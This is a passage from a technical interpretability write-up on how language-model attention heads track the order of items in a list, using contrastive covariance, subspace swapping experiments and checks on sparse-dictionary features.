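|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as one exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal chance for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

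The model uses order in the middle of the list, but imprecisely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues stress the poor results from assuming that the model uses one exact position, an assumption they treat as the prevailing view. A bell curve over positions does much better by itself, so much of that failure comes from assuming that the index is exact.

The geometry of attention may explain some of this imprecision. As with character counts, a single direction isn't enough to pick out every item. If the keys for "ale", "beer" and "cider" encode their indices as −1, 0 and 1 along one direction, the score for "beer" is always the average of the other two and can never be the highest. If 20 items lie along a gentle curve instead, a middle item can score highest, but only by a small margin over its neighbours. This fits another result from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who trained classifiers to read an item's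 place from its vector. The classifiers easily separated the first and last groups but confused the middle ones, especially in longer lists.

The precision at the end of the list needs further explanation, because an item's vector can't depend on whether more items follow. Some prompts put "and" before the last item, which could mark it as the last. The model may also find recent items more easily when it reads the question.

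To find out whether the number of items or the number of tokens causes the problem, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences to shorter lists until they had as many tokens as the 20-group list. The results changed little, so the number of items matters more. They also put filler between the groups, which changes the offsets as in the last row of the table in "Telling order from distance". The overall pattern hardly changed when the text became ten times as long. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first item. Either the model computes the index less accurately in long texts, or its heads match indices less well over long distances.

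### Isolating the order part of a score

Lee and colleagues, whose division of queries into order, word identity and a remainder came up earlier, find these parts with a method called contrastive covariance. It compares the keys that match a query in one respect with the keys that don't:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

Anything that is the same in both averages cancels. The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the directions in the query and the key that produce the match, and the number of large singular values gives the dimension of the subspace.

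For the question "What does Bob have?", the vector at "beer" can contain both Bob's name and the index. To isolate the name, the analyst changes "Bob has the beer" to "Dan has the beer" and compares the keys at "beer" in the two texts. The order is the same in both, so the index cancels.

To isolate the order, the analyst shuffles the pairs many times, always asks about Bob, and compares the key of the drink in Bob's place with the keys of the other drinks. Suppose the head represents the three indices as the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the order part of the score is 2 when the indices match and −1 when they don't. If $I$ is the identity matrix on the plane of the triangle, the outer products of the queries and keys average to $I$ when the indices match and $-0.5\,I$ when they don't. The difference is $1.5\,I$, which has two equal singular values, so the method correctly finds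 that order is two-dimensional.

However, the drink in Bob's place is also Bob's drink, so the name doesn't cancel completely. It adds a direction to $\Delta C$ that separates "Bob" from the other names. Always asking about the same person limits the problem to this single direction. Lee and colleagues also tested the resulting subspace with questions about items they hadn't used to find it, for which this extra direction should make little difference.

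If a matching name adds 3 points to the score, the three drinks get these scores:

| Key | Order part | Name part | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.2% |
| beer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 99.5% |
| cider | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.2% |

If the analyst swaps the order parts of the keys at "ale" and "beer", both drinks score 2 and each gets 49% of the attention. Swapping the name parts as well moves almost all the attention to "ale".

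Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. They used 3,000 prompts with nine objects in nine boxes and studied nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. Swapping either the order part or the identity part moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. In one prompt, splitting the score also showed that the order part favoured a wrong box, an error the total score would have hidden.

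This experiment doesn't fully separate order from distance. In prompts with a fixed template, the third box is always about the same number of tokens from the question. Lee and colleagues don't specify whether they took the queries and keys before or after the rotary encoding. If they took them after, some of the "order" subspace could reflect distance. Repeating the experiment with filler between the boxes would show how much.

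### Naming the index in a list of features

An ordinal index is easier to explain with features than a fixed offset because earlier layers write the index into the residual stream. QK attribution could then show a "second item" feature on the query side matching a "second item" feature on the key side. This match would explain the attention, and the explanation would remain correct if someone added filler to the text. In a rotary model, the pair's weight would still vary with the offset between the two tokens.

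This works only if the dictionary has learned features for the index. The binding studies described above found the index by other means, such as averages and principal components. Some results suggest that a dictionary could learn such features. ACC++, which doesn't use a dictionary, found a signal in GPT-2 for the second item in a pair, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for table rows and columns. Binding IDs also carry over between tasks, so the same directions should recur in many kinds of text, which makes a dictionary more likely to learn them.

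For long lists, the features would probably overlap, as they do for character counts, and the analyst would have to add up their contributions in the same way. In the middle of the list, the total should have a broad peak, and features for names or objects should explain the rest of the preference.

Contrastive covariance offers a way to check whether the dictionary contains the index. Let $q_{\text{order}}$ be the order part of a query, $x_j$ the residual vector at an item and $\hat{x}_j$ the dictionary's reconstruction of it. If the rotation is left out, the order part of the score that the dictionary misses is

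$$q_{\text{order}}^\top W_K (x_j - \hat{x}_j)$$

If this number is about the same for all items, the dictionary has captured the differences in order that the head uses. If it varies as much as the order part itself, those differences are in the error term. The same check on the query side would show whether the dictionary also captures the target index.

A complete list of features for the matching head would still not explain how the model computed the index. Prakash and colleagues estimate that the indices of the characters form by about layer 15 in Llama-3-70B, and Dai and colleagues list the mechanism that produces the ordering subspace as an open question. The model may use a version of the earlier fading marker, in which a head divides its attention equally among the start-of-text marker and all the names so far. The marker would get 1/2 of the attention at "Ann", 1/3 at "Bob" and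 1/4 at "Cal", however much filler came between them. At the tenth and eleventh names, its shares would be 1/11 and 1/12, which are hard to tell apart.
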